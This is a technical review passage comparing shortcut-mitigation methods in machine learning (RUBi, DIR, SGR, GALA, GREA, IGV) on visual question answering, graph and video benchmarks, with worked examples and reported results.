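RUBi and DIR differ on whether the main loss may train the shortcut branch, and each choice suits the method's design. RUBi computes the mask from the example's own question, so the main loss trains the branch to produce a mask that predicts the right answer, as intended. RUBi also depends on this gradient. Its branch network outputs one number per answer for the mask, and an extra linear layer turns the same numbers into the branch's own prediction. That layer can rearrange the numbers freely, so only the main loss, not the question-only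 loss, pushes the number for "yellow" to be high when the answer is probably "yellow". If RUBi applied DIR's stop-gradient to its mask, the mask might have no consistent meaning.

DIR computes the mask from the complement of a different graph, which carries almost no information about the label. If the main loss could train the branch, the branch would learn to produce whatever mask increases that loss least on average. It would stop representing the shortcut, so swapping complements would have little effect. The selector could also lower the loss by moving base edges from the complement into the rationale, where they could no longer produce a harmful mask. DIR's stop-gradient prevents both.

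Blocking gradients has drawbacks. In RUBi, the main loss can train the branch to adapt its mask to negative scores, but in DIR nothing corrects the reversal that negative scores cause. This problem doesn't arise if DIR's scores are probabilities, which are never negative. Wu and colleagues describe them as probabilities in one place and as logits, which can be negative, in another. DIR's encoder also learns only from the main loss on rationales, so the shortcut classifier has to use features that were not trained for its task.

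The shortcut classifier can still find a strong shortcut. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, Wu and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.529 for its predictions, where lower entropy means more confidence. Uniform guessing would give 1.10, and a classifier that knew exactly how often each base goes with each motif would give about 0.39. On test graphs, where the shortcut is gone, the shortcut classifier's accuracy was 33.43%, about chance. Together, these results indicate that it had learned to predict the motif from the base.

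On the Graph-SST2 sentiment data, the same kind of classifier reached 81.14% on test sentences, only 2.15 points below DIR. The complements must therefore contain a good deal of real sentiment, so treating them as pure shortcut is a mistake that stopping gradients does not fix.

These arguments about blocking gradients follow from the equations, but the original ablations do not test them. Wu and colleagues' main ablation removed only DIR's variance term. Cadene and colleagues removed the question-only loss entirely, which is different from letting its gradient reach the encoder.

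### RUBi's results

Cadene and colleagues tested RUBi mainly on VQA-CP v2, which rearranges the questions of VQA v2 so that the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, 80% of the training answers about the colour of bananas are "yellow", while most of the test answers are "green". RUBi raised the accuracy of their own network from 38.46% to 47.11%, and that of two established networks, SAN (from 24.96% to 37.63%) and UpDn (from 39.74% to 44.23%).

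A simpler remedy achieves part of this gain. Sampling the training questions so that all answers to each type of question were equally common raised accuracy to 42.11% without any branch or mask.

The question-only loss matters more for some networks than others. Removing it lowered accuracy from 47.11% to 46.11% on the RUBi paper's own network, from 37.63% to 36.96% on SAN, and from 44.23% to 39.47% on UpDn. The UpDn result is slightly below ordinary training, so the mask alone did not help that network. Replacing the mask's sigmoid with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, lowered accuracy by 7.09 points.

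On ordinary VQA v2, RUBi reduced accuracy from 63.10% to 61.16%. Some loss is expected because the shortcuts also work on its test questions, so a model that ignores them misses some answers it would have guessed correctly.

A more direct test is whether the model focuses on the right part of the image. Cadene and colleagues compared each network's attention, the weight it gives to each image region, with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. With RUBi, the rank correlation rose from 0.431 to 0.443 on their own network and from 0.191 to 0.210 on SAN, but fell from 0.449 to 0.446 on UpDn. The figure for people is 0.623. The researchers trained these models on an older version of the data set, so the correlations were not measured on the VQA-CP models, but the results give little sign that RUBi improves a model's attention.

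### Whether the gains come from the image

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) argues that high scores on VQA-CP often come from a peculiarity of the benchmark. For each question type, answers that are common in the training set tend to be rare in the test set, so a model can score well by avoiding the common training answers, whatever the image contains.

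To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that uses only the first few words of the question and picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. The table compares it with RUBi and with a variant of RUBi from *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) that changes how the model uses the shortcut branch at test time.

| VQA-CP v2 test questions | Ordinary training | RUBi | RUBi, variant by Niu and colleagues | Inverted random guesses |
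|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.46 | 47.11 | 54.69 | 31.81 |
| Yes/no | 42.85 | 68.65 | 89.90 | 83.25 |
| Number | 12.81 | 20.28 | 32.39 | 49.30 |
| Other | 43.20 | 43.18 | 42.01 | 0.02 |

Random guessing beats RUBi by almost 15 points on yes/no questions and by 29 on number questions. RUBi's entire gain comes from these two groups, and it makes no difference on the other questions, which have too many possible answers for random guessing to work well. Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on those other questions.

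A model trained with RUBi can learn to invert the answers without using the image. Suppose that 80% of the training answers to a question are "yes", the mask is 0.9 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", and the main model gives "yes" a score of 3.33 and "no" a score of 5.38 whatever the image. The masked scores are 3.00 and 1.61, which give "yes" a probability of 80% and fit the training data perfectly. Once the branch is removed, the same main-model scores give "yes" a probability of 11%. Scores of 2.22 and 2.05 would fit the training data equally well but give 54%, and scores of 1.11 and −1.29 would give 92%. Training determines only the difference between the masked scores, so the model could learn any of these three pairs.

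Cadene and colleagues report a case that fits this pattern. Most training answers to "is this person skiing" are "yes" and most test answers are "no", and RUBi answered "no" 80% of the time. The model may have checked for skis, or it may have learned to answer "yes" less often. In their attention maps, RUBi focuses on the skier's boots, but the ordinary model focuses on the same region and answers wrongly.

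The variant by Niu and colleagues starts from a causal reading of RUBi. The question affects the answer directly, which is the shortcut, and also through what the model works out from question and image together. They estimate the direct effect by imagining that the model hears the question but has no information from the image, which they represent by replacing every z_k with a learned constant c. Subtracting that from the ordinary masked score leaves

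z_k · σ(u_k) − c · σ(u_k) = (z_k − c) · σ(u_k).

This keeps the branch at test time, which preserves useful context, such as the fact that "what color" calls for a colour. It improved accuracy by 7.6 points. However, the gain again comes from yes/no and number questions, and when c is larger than the scores, the formula favours answers to which the branch assigns low probability. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger inversion.

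Niu's team also tried formulas that avoid the problem with negative scores, because a higher branch score for an answer always raises that answer's combined score. Two of these formulas reached 49.57% and 49.42% on the same network when the branch was dropped at test time, as in RUBi.

HINT and SCR train a model to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, replaced those regions with irrelevant or random ones. HINT scored 48.2% on VQA-CP with the proper regions, 48.0% with irrelevant ones and 48.1% with random ones, while the plain network scored 40.1%. SCR showed the same pattern. Penalising the plain network for giving any answer at all, on a fixed 1% of the training data, raised its score to 48.9%. They did not test RUBi, but their experiments show that a model can gain as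 much as RUBi did without using the image any better.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend methods like HINT and SCR. The image features these models receive often lack the relevant object, in which case no method can teach a model to look at it. When Reich and Schultz corrected the evaluation conditions, the methods worked much better. This answers part of the criticism of visual grounding but does not support RUBi, which gives the model no information about where to look.

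Three of RUBi's developers later came close to accepting the criticism in *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021), which Teney co-authored. The study searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict the answer from words in the question, objects in the image, or both. One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right 98% of the time in training, but it fails when someone asks which sport people play on the field behind the racket. About 90% of the 1.12 million rules found combine words and objects.

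They then collected 63,298 validation questions on which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. UpDn scored 33.91% on these when trained normally and 32.25% with RUBi. RUBi also lowered its accuracy on the full validation set, from 63.52% to 61.88%. RUBi does not help here because its branch receives no information about the racket, so the mask cannot represent the rule. Dancette and colleagues suggest that several methods, including RUBi, may have exploited the difference between the training and test answers in VQA-CP.

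The common practice of checking a method on VQA v2 can also hide the loss of accuracy. Answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so a method that inverts the answer distribution loses less accuracy there. Teney and colleagues showed this with their own simple method, which penalises the model for giving the right answer when the question is paired with a random image. It raised VQA-CP test accuracy from 38.82% to 55.37%. On questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, accuracy fell from 64.73% to 54.24%, but when they retrained on VQA v2, it fell by less than three points. The two-point loss that Cadene's team measured on VQA v2 may therefore understate how much accuracy RUBi loses on data like its own training data.

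### Reversing the gradient instead of blocking it

A stop-gradient multiplies the gradient of the shortcut loss by zero before it reaches the shared encoder. Ordinary joint training multiplies it by one. Gradient reversal multiplies it by a negative number, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the shortcut branch's predictions worse.

*Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) puts a gradient reversal between the question encoder and a question-only classifier. Setting the reversal strength to zero disables the method, because the classifier can influence the main model only through that gradient. RUBi and DIR can block this gradient because their shortcut branch influences the main model through the mask.

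Gradient reversal targets shortcut information directly, but the main model also needs information from the question to find the answer in the image. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, found that strong reversal removed nearly all the information in the encoded question that could distinguish between answers. They added a second term that compares the uncertainty of the two predictions, which made training more stable. With UpDn, their full method raised VQA-CP accuracy from 39.74% to 41.17%, but accuracy on "other" questions fell from 46.05% to 35.48%. RUBi reached 39.61% on those questions with the same network, which is still clearly below the baseline.

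Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared several approaches under one protocol. Their version of RUBi feeds the branch an explicit label for the shortcut, while LNL, a gradient-reversal method, is meant to remove that label from the main model's features. Learning from Failure (LfF) needs no such label. Its branch is trained with a loss that gives more weight to examples the branch already gets right, so the branch specialises in whatever is easy. The main model is then trained with more weight on examples the branch gets wrong. The table shows accuracy averaged over groups, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones.

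| Method | CelebA: hair colour, with gender as the shortcut | Biased MNIST: digits with seven shortcuts | GQA: questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| RUBi | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient reversal (LNL) | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| LfF | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |

RUBi worked well when there was a single, labeled shortcut but badly on GQA, where it is unclear which variable to label. Gradient reversal did not beat ordinary training on any dataset. LfF did much better on the digits but slightly worse on hair colour. The CelebA and GQA figures come from single runs, so the small differences there mean little, but RUBi's drop of about 20 points on GQA is probably real.

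### Catching the shortcut early in training

LfF assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than causes. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from shortcut*, apply the same assumption to graphs. In their method, SGR, they first train an ordinary graph network for only two to four passes through the data, hoping it will learn the shortcut and little else. They then freeze this network, so later gradients can't change it, and use it to guide the selector.

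Let h_r be the vector for the rationale, h_e the vector for the complement and h_s the vector that the frozen network computes for the whole graph. One term of the training objective minimises

I(h_r; h_s) − I(h_e; h_s),

where I is mutual information, which SGR has to estimate. The first part removes shortcut information from the rationale, and the second moves it into the complement. SGR also swaps complements between graphs, much as DIR does. But swapping cannot detect a shortcut inside the rationale, whereas the first part of this term penalises it directly, provided that the frozen network has captured the right thing.

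Yue and colleagues tested that assumption on 3,000 balanced Spurious-Motif graphs plus 1,000 in which a cycle is attached to a tree. After two passes, the loss was close to zero on the added graphs but had not converged on the balanced ones. This supports the idea that biased examples are easier, but it does not show that the network had learned only the tree. About two thirds of the trees in this mixture come with a cycle, so a well-calibrated network that used only the tree would have a loss of about 0.41 on the added graphs. The near-zero loss suggests that the network had also started to recognise the cycle, which is the cause of the label.

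On MolBACE, a molecule data set with no planted shortcut, SGR performed best when the first network had trained for three passes, and worse when it had trained for longer. Yue's team interpret this as the point where the network begins to learn real causes. Without guidance from the frozen network, SGR's performance on the molecule data sets fell to about the level of CAL, an earlier method that also separates causes from shortcuts. Adding the guidance to CAL improved its results on the molecule data by 2.82% on average with one type of graph network.

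The timing relies on a guess about the data, and Yue and colleagues chose the number of passes by searching between one and five. They warn that SGR can do harm when a data set has no strong shortcut, because the first network then learns the real explanation and the selector learns to avoid it. They suggest first checking whether an ordinary rationale-based model loses much accuracy on data from a different distribution. This check, like tuning DIR, requires data in which the shortcut no longer holds.

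## Two-piece graphs: when swapping strengthens the shortcut

Swapping complements tests only what the selector left out of the rationale. Even so, Wu and colleagues prove that the true cause, and nothing else, satisfies DIR's objective. Their proofs depend on assumptions about how the graphs are generated. If one of these assumptions fails, swapping can remove the true relation from the training data and leave the false one in place.

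### What DIR's proofs assume

Wu and colleagues make these assumptions:

- Each graph consists of two separate parts, C and S. C determines the label, apart from some independent noise.
- Given C, neither S nor any portion of S carries further information about the label.
- S does not cause C.
- Only one subset of the graph qualifies as C.

They also need to know the size of C. If several subsets qualify, they prefer the smallest. Finding it is computationally infeasible for large graphs, so they fix the rationale's size in advance.

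Under these assumptions, the true cause satisfies the objective. Setting S to any value s leaves the joint distribution of C and Y unchanged, as in the earlier calculation with houses and trees. The ideal predictor, which reads only C, therefore has the same loss for every s, so the variance term is zero. No other predictor has a lower mean loss. To prove uniqueness, Wu and colleagues consider a predictor that gives a different answer on some graph and argue that its loss must be higher.

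In this argument, the rival also uses the true C, and the interventions act on the true S. The proofs therefore never compare a selector that found C with one that picked S by mistake. That is the comparison that matters during training, because DIR swaps whatever the selector rejected.

Wu and colleagues describe a case that violates their first assumption. Each graph contains several motifs of one type, and that type is the label. Motifs of one type usually form a line and those of another type usually form a ring, so the way the motifs connect is the shortcut. Cutting a ring into two lines destroys the shortcut but also loses part of the cause. No selector can put the cause in one subgraph and the shortcut in another, and Wu and colleagues place such graphs outside the scope of DIR. They suggest explaining those models through the network's internal variables instead of through subgraphs.

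Later methods often keep similar assumptions. *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* (2024) defines the rationale by the same independence between the label and the complement. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) goes further by disregarding noise, so the causal subgraph fully determines the label.

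### Adding noise to the causal piece

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) study what happens when the shortcut predicts the label more reliably than the cause does. They use a simple family of artificial data sets called two-piece graphs. Each graph joins a causal piece to a shortcut piece, and its label is positive or negative with equal probability. The causal piece differs from the label with probability α, and the shortcut piece differs from it with probability β.

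The value of α is the same in every environment, while β varies. Only this stability makes one piece "causal" here, because the recipe generates both pieces from the label.

For example, let houses and trees go with positive labels, and cycles and ladders with negative ones. The motif (house or cycle) is the causal piece, and the base is the tree or ladder. If α = 0.25 and we pool two equally large environments with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the average β is 0.15, so the motif matches the label in 75% of graphs and the base in 85%.

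These graphs violate DIR's independence assumption because the base still carries information about the label when the motif is given. A graph with a house has a 75% chance of a positive label overall, but the chance is 94% when the house is on a tree and only 35% when it is on a ladder.

Since the base predicts the label better than the motif does, a selector may well choose the base as the rationale. DIR then pairs each base with a random motif and keeps the base's original label. The next table shows the effect on 400 graphs with positive labels.

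| Graph | Original data | Swapped, correct split | Swapped, reversed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| House on a tree | 255 | 150 | 170 |
| House on a ladder | 45 | 150 | 30 |
| Cycle on a tree | 85 | 50 | 170 |
| Cycle on a ladder | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Motif matches the label | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Base matches the label | 85% | 50% | 85% |

With the correct split, swapping makes the base useless for predicting the label and leaves the motif as informative as before. With the reversed split, swapping changes (α, β) from (0.25, 0.15) to (0.5, 0.15), so the motif no longer has any relation to the label, while the base predicts it as well as before. Training on these graphs therefore does not push the model back toward the motif. Chen and colleagues expect a milder version of the same problem when the rationale contains only part of the shortcut.

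DIR's objective does not correct the mistake. The best predictor that uses only the motif has a cross-entropy loss of 0.56, and the best one that uses only the base has a loss of 0.42. The variance is zero for both, as in the earlier example of a wrong split. The reversed split therefore has the lower objective for any value of λ.

When the causal piece has no noise (α = 0), the mean loss favours the correct split instead, because a predictor that uses the motif can reach a loss of zero, while the loss for the base stays at 0.42. In two-piece graphs, the mean loss favours the correct split only when α is smaller than β. Spurious-Motif has no noise on the causal piece, so DIR's main benchmark omits the case in which its objective favours the wrong split.

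Noise alone would not cause the failure. Suppose the base depended on the label only through the motif, and agreed with the motif in 90% of graphs. It would then match the label in 0.9 · 0.75 + 0.1 · 0.25 = 70% of graphs, fewer than the 75% the motif matches. A shortcut can beat a noisy cause only if it has some other connection to the label. The overall verdict in a beer review, for example, has such a connection because it is partly an effect of the smell score.

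### Two worlds with the same data

Instead of generating new environments, a method can try to infer which environment each training graph came from. Chen and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any method that receives only pooled graphs and labels. Consider two possible worlds, each with two equally large environments:

| | (α, β) in environment 1 | (α, β) in environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
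| World A, the motif is causal | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| World B, the base is causal | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |

Here α always refers to the motif and β to the base, so that the rows are comparable. In each world, the motif and the base both match the label in 64% of the pooled graphs, only the motif matches in 16%, only the base in 16%, and neither in 4%. Because the worlds are observationally equivalent, an algorithm must treat them alike however much of this data it receives, so it picks the wrong piece in one of them.

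Environment labels would settle the question. In World A, the motif matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, but the base matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Invariant Rationalization uses this kind of difference.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *ZIN* that when the environments are unknown, learning invariant features is impossible without further assumptions or information. They infer the environments from auxiliary information about the examples. Chen and colleagues object that this information is often unavailable or expensive for graphs, and that nobody can verify whether it meets the requirements without more assumptions. They instead propose two conditions on the training data.

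Variation sufficiency requires that, for every shortcut, at least two training environments differ in how the shortcut relates to the label, while the causal part's relation to the label stays the same. Otherwise the shortcut would be indistinguishable from a cause, as it would in Invariant Rationalization.

Variation consistency requires the same part of the graph, either the causal part or the shortcut, to predict the label better in every training environment. World A violates this condition because the base is the better predictor in one environment and the worse one in the other. Chen and colleagues consider the condition realistic for molecules. They argue that the way researchers collect data will rarely change whether a functional group, such as –OH, or the molecule's scaffold is the better predictor.

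However, two different worlds can satisfy both conditions and still produce the same pooled data. If the motif is causal and the environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), the pooled data are (0.25, 0.15). If the base is causal and the environments are (0.2, 0.15) and (0.3, 0.15), the pooled data are again (0.25, 0.15). The base is the better predictor in all four environments, and the strength of the shortcut varies between environments in each world. An algorithm therefore needs some additional basis for choosing one piece over the other.

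The problem is much easier to solve when the environments are known. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments are enough to identify a whole causal graph if the noise behind every variable shifts between environments. It is an open question what can be identified when only some of the noise shifts.

### GALA: comparing an assistant's successes and failures

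Chen and colleagues' method, GALA, gets the missing information from an auxiliary model called an environment assistant. The assistant is a classifier trained in the usual way, so it should learn the shortcut if it is the stronger predictor. GALA divides the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. It then trains the selector to choose similar rationales for graphs with the same label but from different groups.

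Formally, the predictor maximises I(C; Y), where C is now the selected rationale, and the selector maximises

I(Cᵖ; Cⁿ | Y).

Here Cᵖ is a rationale from a correctly classified graph and Cⁿ is one from a misclassified graph. In practice, a contrastive loss replaces this quantity. It pulls together the vectors of rationales with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The loss updates the selector and the predictor, but no gradient reaches the assistant.

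In the example with 400 positive graphs, an assistant that has learned the base classifies the 340 graphs with trees correctly and the 60 with ladders incorrectly. Houses appear in 255 of the 340 and 45 of the 60, which is 75% of each group. Trees appear in every correctly classified graph and in none of the others. Only the motif has the same distribution in both groups, so the selector should choose it.

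The same reasoning fails if the assistant has learned the cause, because GALA would then select the shortcut as the piece that looks alike across the groups. Chen and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that, given the label, the shortcuts in the two groups share no information. In effect, it assumes that the assistant has divided the data by the shortcut. SGR, the method that freezes a briefly trained network, relies on a similar assumption. If the causal piece is the stronger predictor, Chen and colleagues expect the assistant to learn both pieces, but the pair of identical-looking worlds shows that learning both cannot always be enough.

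The assistant also needs to make mistakes. If it fits the training data too closely, the misclassified group has very few graphs, so GALA repeats the smaller group several times during training. Chen and colleagues also tried grouping the graphs by clustering the assistant's internal vectors. This worked better on the artificial data when the assistant had learned the shortcut well. On drug data, however, the clusters matched the real environments poorly, and grouping the graphs by whether the assistant classified them correctly generally worked better.

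### GREA and GALA in the same tests

Chen and colleagues used GREA to represent methods that recombine graphs, and left DIR out of their main comparisons because they regard GREA as a more sophisticated version of it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, designed GREA for data sets with few training graphs. Its selector gives each node v a probability m_v of belonging to the rationale. A separate network computes a vector h_v for each node, and GREA adds these up to represent the rationale and the complement:

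r = Σ_v m_v · h_v and e = Σ_v (1 − m_v) · h_v.

GREA adds the rationale vector of graph i to the complement vector of every other graph in the batch, and trains the predictor to give each sum the label of graph i. It also trains the predictor on the rationale vector alone, which the model uses after training. A penalty keeps the average m_v close to a chosen size. GREA has no shortcut branch, so there is no gradient to block between branches.

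The network computes each h_v from the whole graph, so the vector for a node in the rationale also contains information about its neighbours in the complement. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an atom's meaning depends on its surroundings. But it also means the swap does not completely remove the original background, and a shortcut can enter the rationale vector through neighbouring nodes.

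Liu and colleagues found large benefits from swapping on small data sets. One task was to predict the oxygen permeability of polymers in a set of 595 graphs. With GCN, a standard graph network, GREA explained 94% of the variance in the test data, compared with 46% without swapping and 14% for DIR. The polymers were split at random, with no deliberate shift in the test data, so this gain probably comes from more varied training examples. On the HIV task, where training and test molecules have different scaffolds, swapping raised ROC-AUC from 77.7% to 79.3% with GIN.

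For the two-piece test, Chen and colleagues used three classes, with 3,000 training graphs per class. A strength of 0.8 means a piece matches the label 80% of the time and is random otherwise. The shortcuts in the test graphs are random. Guessing gives 33%, and a model that relied perfectly on the causal piece would score about 87% at a strength of 0.8 and 80% at 0.7. The table also includes a network that selects a subgraph but has no protection against shortcuts, and CIGA, which compares rationales much as GALA does but without an assistant.

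| Strength of causal piece, shortcut | Ordinary training | Selector only | GREA | CIGA | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 77.33 | 83.84 | 82.86 | 84.03 | 84.27 |
| 0.8, 0.7 | 75.65 | 83.05 | 82.72 | 83.21 | 83.65 |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 51.37 | 53.37 | 50.34 | 57.87 | 76.42 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 42.73 | 38.28 | 39.01 | 43.62 | 72.50 |

When the causal piece is stronger, every method with a selector does well. When the shortcut is stronger, GREA's accuracy falls to 50% and 39%, as the counting argument predicts. GREA outperforms the network that has only a selector in just the last row, and by less than a point, so its good scores in the top rows don't come from swapping.

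GALA is the only method in the table that remains accurate in all four settings. But Chen and colleagues set the shortcut's strength 0.2 lower in the validation data than in the training data. This difference gives the researcher a second environment when tuning a method, which is information that is unavailable in the impossibility proof's setting. GALA's lead is still meaningful because the other methods had the same validation data, but the experiment does not show that pooled training data are enough.

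A version of the MNIST digits reproduces the worked example almost exactly. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Chen and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels (α = 0.25), then coloured the images so that colour disagreed with the label in 15% of the training data on average (β = 0.15) and 90% of the test data. A model that used only colour would score 10% on the test data, and one that used only shape could reach 75%. GREA scored 12.77%, ordinary training 21.56% and GALA 68.94%.

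In these graphs, each node is an image patch that carries its own colour. A selector cannot keep the shape and discard the colour, so the data also violate DIR's assumption that cause and shortcut are separate subgraphs. GALA kept 80% of the edges. It presumably succeeded because its contrastive loss also affects how the network represents the selected patches, and can teach the network to ignore their colour. If so, the high accuracy is weak evidence that the rationale itself is a good explanation. The validation images had the same reversed colours as the test images, which again helped with tuning.

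The gains were smaller on six drug discovery data sets, where the test molecules came from different assays or had different scaffolds or sizes. GALA had the highest ROC-AUC on all six, 0.8 to 3.8 points above ordinary training. GREA scored below ordinary training on all six, for example 66.87% against 76.42% in one assay comparison. On Graph-SST2, the sentiment data, GALA reached 83.60%, GREA 82.40% and ordinary training 81.54%.

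*A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) describes GALA's assumptions as essential for learning invariances on graphs. Researchers applying GALA would still need some evidence that its assistant model has learned the shortcut and not the cause, and the training data alone cannot always provide it.

### Treating many nodes as one causal variable

DIR, GREA and GALA all treat a whole subgraph as a single variable, called C or S. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference*, argue that this step can invalidate the causal analysis before any training begins. Causal inference usually relies on two assumptions. The causal Markov assumption is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal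 graph implies.

Suppose one subgraph has features a and b, another has features c and d, a causes c, and d causes b. If a researcher merges a with b and c with d, each merged variable is both a cause and an effect of the other. A causal graph without loops allows only one arrow between them, and either direction misrepresents some of the dependences. Gao and colleagues use a structure of this kind to prove that merging can break the Markov assumption. If a and b are also independent of each other, the merged graph cannot express that either. The proof shows that merging fails in some cases, but their introduction claims that it "inevitably" violates both premises.

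*CGRL* (2026) raises a related objection for tasks that classify individual nodes in one large graph. Each node's representation depends on its neighbours, so splitting the graph into one invariant part and one spurious part is often too coarse.

The alternative is to treat every node and edge as a separate variable, but recovering the causal structure then takes a great many interventions. If an intervention can change only one variable at a time, Gao and colleagues put the minimum at roughly

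(n − r) / 2,

where n is the number of variables, including labels, and r is the number of maximal cliques, the largest groups in which every variable connects to every other. For CiteSeer, a citation network of 3,312 documents, they estimate that the minimum would be several thousand. Changing several variables at once lowers the bound, but it still grows with the size of the data. This is the cost of recovering the structure accurately, and a model that only needs to predict well may get by with less.

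Gao and colleagues also prove that merging is safe under two conditions. A merged cause of the label must not contain both a cause and an effect of some other variable, and direct causes of the label must not be merged with anything. Checking either condition requires knowing something about the causal structure, which a method like DIR can learn only from its own selector.

To test these ideas, they built artificial molecules and citation networks with known causes, and used a version of Spurious-Motif. They began with data that contained no shortcut, on which six graph networks, including DIR, approached 100% accuracy. Adding a shortcut to 90% of the graphs reduced accuracy. They then intervened, using the true split to replace the whole shortcut with the same fixed subgraph in every example, and accuracy returned almost to its original level.

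This result supports the idea that interventions work when someone already knows what to change. But the problem in this experiment is much easier than the one DIR is meant to solve. A shortcut that is identical in every graph carries no information about the label, so any reasonable classifier should learn to ignore it. The three ordinary networks in the experiment also recovered.

Gao and colleagues also deliberately put part of the shortcut into the causal part, so that the intervention left it unchanged. Accuracy fell as this share increased. It fell less on the simple motif graphs than on the artificial molecules and citation networks, so Spurious-Motif may underestimate how much a selector's mistakes matter in practice. Gao and colleagues treat the decline as indirect support for their conditions on merging, but a simpler explanation is that a model can use whatever part of the shortcut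 the intervention leaves in place. They did not test the opposite mistake, in which part of the cause ends up among the features to be changed, which is the mistake that destroys the true relation in two-piece graphs.

Learning the right cause may not be enough either. Gao and colleagues trained networks on graphs that contained only causal elements, and these networks did well on similar test graphs. Their accuracy dropped sharply when shortcut elements appeared in 70% of the test data, even though training had given them no shortcut to learn. Training had also never required them to ignore an irrelevant part, which swapping does teach if the split is correct. DIR and two other causal methods generally withstood stronger shortcuts better than ordinary networks did, but they also lost considerable accuracy when shortcut strength reached 90%.

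Gao and colleagues propose REC, which simplifies the graph instead of trying to divide it correctly. At every layer, it multiplies each node's vector by a learned value between 0 and 1, and it suppresses nodes more readily as training proceeds. With REC, DIR's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.0% on the artificial molecules and from 52.5% to 57.5% on the artificial citation networks, though the standard deviations were between five and seven points. Averaged over seven data sets, REC improved DIR by 3.4 points and GCN, which has no causal component, by 4.7. REC probably helps by removing distracting input in general, without making the split between cause and shortcut more accurate.

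## Video question answering: replacing the clips that should not matter

In video question answering, a model answers a written question about a video. The rationale is a set of clips, and the right set depends on the question, so a clip that is irrelevant to one question may contain the answer to another.

*Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a video of a man jumping on a running track, with the question "What is the man doing?" Most training videos that show a track have the answer "race", so an ordinary model gives that answer for this video too. The paper's method, IGV, is meant to select the clips that show the jump. It trains the model to give the same answer when other scenery, such as clouds or the sea, replaces the track.

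### How IGV selects and replaces clips

IGV divides each video into 16 clips. The selector compares each clip with the question and gives the clip two scores, one for belonging to the rationale and one for belonging to the complement. Soft weights would let some of the complement into every prediction, so IGV assigns each clip entirely to one side using Gumbel-Softmax, the technique that Dai and Goebel use for words. In its standard form, a clip with scores of 0.12 and 0.03 joins the rationale with probability 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.03), or 80%.

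Each set of scores sums to one over the 16 clips, so the selector can favour the rationale for up to 15 of them. No term in the training objective keeps the rationale small.

Like DIR, IGV has a memory bank, but IGV's holds clips from other training videos. IGV keeps the rationale and the question, and replaces the complement with random clips from the bank. The replacements must not contain scenes relevant to the question. Otherwise, a clip of a man surfing could end up in the jumping video, and "surf" would be a reasonable answer to "What is the man doing?" Li and colleagues state this rule in a footnote but give no procedure for enforcing it. For such a general question, clips from many videos would break the rule.

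### The three losses

Let c be the rationale, t the complement, v* the edited video, q the question and a the right answer. The same predictor f handles all three inputs, and training minimises

CE(f(c, q), a) + λ₁ · KL(f(t, q), uniform) + λ₂ · KL(f(v*, q), f(c, q)).

CE is the cross-entropy loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term trains the predictor to give the right answer from the rationale. The second trains it to give every answer the same probability when it is given only the complement. The third trains it to make the same prediction from the edited video and from the rationale alone. After training, IGV uses only the rationale to answer.

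Suppose there are five possible answers, and the track clips alone lead the predictor to give "race" a probability of 80% and the others 5% each. The uniform-answer loss is then 0.83. Training can lower it by teaching the predictor to ignore the track or by having the selector move the track into the rationale. Moving clips into the rationale is useful when the selector has left out the jump, a mistake that the agreement loss cannot detect. But it also brings in shortcuts, an objection Yin and colleagues raised for graphs. Once the track is in the rationale, IGV no longer replaces it.

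If the selector reverses the split, choosing the track as the rationale and the jump as the complement, two of the losses reinforce the mistake. The uniform-answer loss trains the predictor to ignore the jump, and the agreement loss requires the same answer whatever replaces the jump. Only the first loss counteracts the reversal, mainly on videos where the track suggests the wrong answer.

### A uniform answer or a shortcut branch

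RUBi and DIR, unlike IGV, assume that the shortcut carries information about the label, and they train a shortcut branch to capture it. IGV has no such branch, and Li and colleagues describe no stop-gradient. The uniform-answer loss is meant to change how the main predictor responds to the complement, so its gradient has to reach that predictor.

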